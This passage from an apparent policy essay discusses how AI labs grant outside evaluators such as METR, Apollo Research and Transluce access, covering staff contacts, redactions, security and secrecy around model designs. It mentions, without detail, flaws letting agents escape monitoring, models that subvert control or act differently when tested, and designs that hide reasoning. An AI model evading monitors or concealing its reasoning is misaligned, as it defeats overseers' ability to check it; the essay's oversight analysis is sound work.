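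| Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | Six people, on risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architectures | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, November 2026 | Six people for four months, on whether models subvert control | Staff approved in advance; no Slack | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo can explain |
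| OpenAI with Transluce, November 2026 | Six weeks, on the quality of alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance | No public results about internal-only models |

METR's new work at OpenAI covers misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower scope than the broad survey METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Whether it does is one of the most useful things an insider could report.

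Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September. Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching auditors negotiate with the company for slightly better access that same week and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI replied to such criticism that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

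### Evaluators still depend on staff

Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. An engineer who knew which logs mattered could have saved them a lot of time. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

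OpenAI's terms with Apollo make such help risky to offer. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. Management will therefore learn that she has something to say before she can discuss a problem it would rather avoid. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable guard against rumor, and Apollo can say publicly if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

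Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect, because its staff can talk to METR about most things by default. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But SB 53 doesn't protect an employee for telling an evaluator about a danger, and the outside recipients on Ganz and Koch's list are authorities and members of Congress. A law could also protect disclosures to embedded evaluators, at least for information within the scope of their work. This would put security at less risk than protecting disclosures to the press, because evaluators have already signed confidentiality agreements. It would also give staff the clear rules on outside contacts that Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write.

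If a lab controls what evaluators publish, even good access may not help the public. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opened with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Such a statement lets readers know whether anything important was removed, even if they can't see the redacted text, and they can ask why if a later report lacks one.

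The monitoring pilot had weaker terms. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Part of the reason for this caution is that a full account would have described ways for agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

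Evaluators are also a security risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a spy who got into METR might learn about four competitors at once. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company devices and premises reduces this risk without narrowing what they can see, so it is a better precaution than a list of approved staff.

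A lab that wanted to keep evaluators from finding a danger could assign them a harmless subject, keep their visits short or label awkward material as intellectual property. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the pilot's limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under. Such disclosure doesn't stop a lab from narrowing access, but it lets outsiders see that the lab has done so. But all these arrangements are voluntary, and the labs choose their evaluators.

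### Sharing results and locking up designs

An appealing compromise would let labs restrict access to weights and model designs as tightly as they like while sharing evaluation results with staff and evaluators. This should work for most dangers, because employees can warn about them based on test results alone. Anthropic's agreement with METR makes roughly this distinction.

The compromise fails when the danger comes from the model's design, as in the dispute at OpenAI over models that write down less of their reasoning. A person familiar with the evaluators' negotiations told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Under Anthropic's terms, METR could study how a model behaves but couldn't ask staff how the model's architecture works, even if METR suspected that the architecture was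 hiding the model's reasoning.

Testing can make up for part of this. Korbak and colleagues write that the monitorability of frontier models is degrading, and Korbak had worked at OpenAI on why it dropped in Astra-class models. A lab could circulate the measured drop without revealing its cause. Apollo's pilot will similarly examine whether people could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert control.

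But a lab can test a model only after paying to train it, and by then it has a strong reason to use the model. People who know the plan can object earlier, when changing it costs much less. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so a good score is weaker evidence than knowing that the design forces the model to write its reasoning down.

A lab could instead disclose only the worrying property, for example that a planned model can reason for much longer without writing anything down. But that may also be a valuable secret, because a competitor who learns that an approach works has a good reason to try it. Pachocki and the dismissed researchers all feared the race that could result. The Information's story about Astra revealed little more than such a property, and it set off OpenAI's leak investigation.

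A narrower exception could follow the chemical standard, which requires a manufacturer that keeps a chemical's identity from the public to reveal it to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient. A lab could keep its architectures from most staff and evaluators but show them to one or two independent reviewers, who would report only whether a new design made the model harder to monitor. This would add one or two people who could leak the design. The lab might try to choose lenient reviewers, or describe a major change as a routine improvement that needs no review, so its engineers would need a protected way to tell the reviewers what it had left out. Any agreement among labs not to build such models would probably need the same kind of reviewer, because competitors would not show each other their designs and would otherwise have to trust each other's claims about them.
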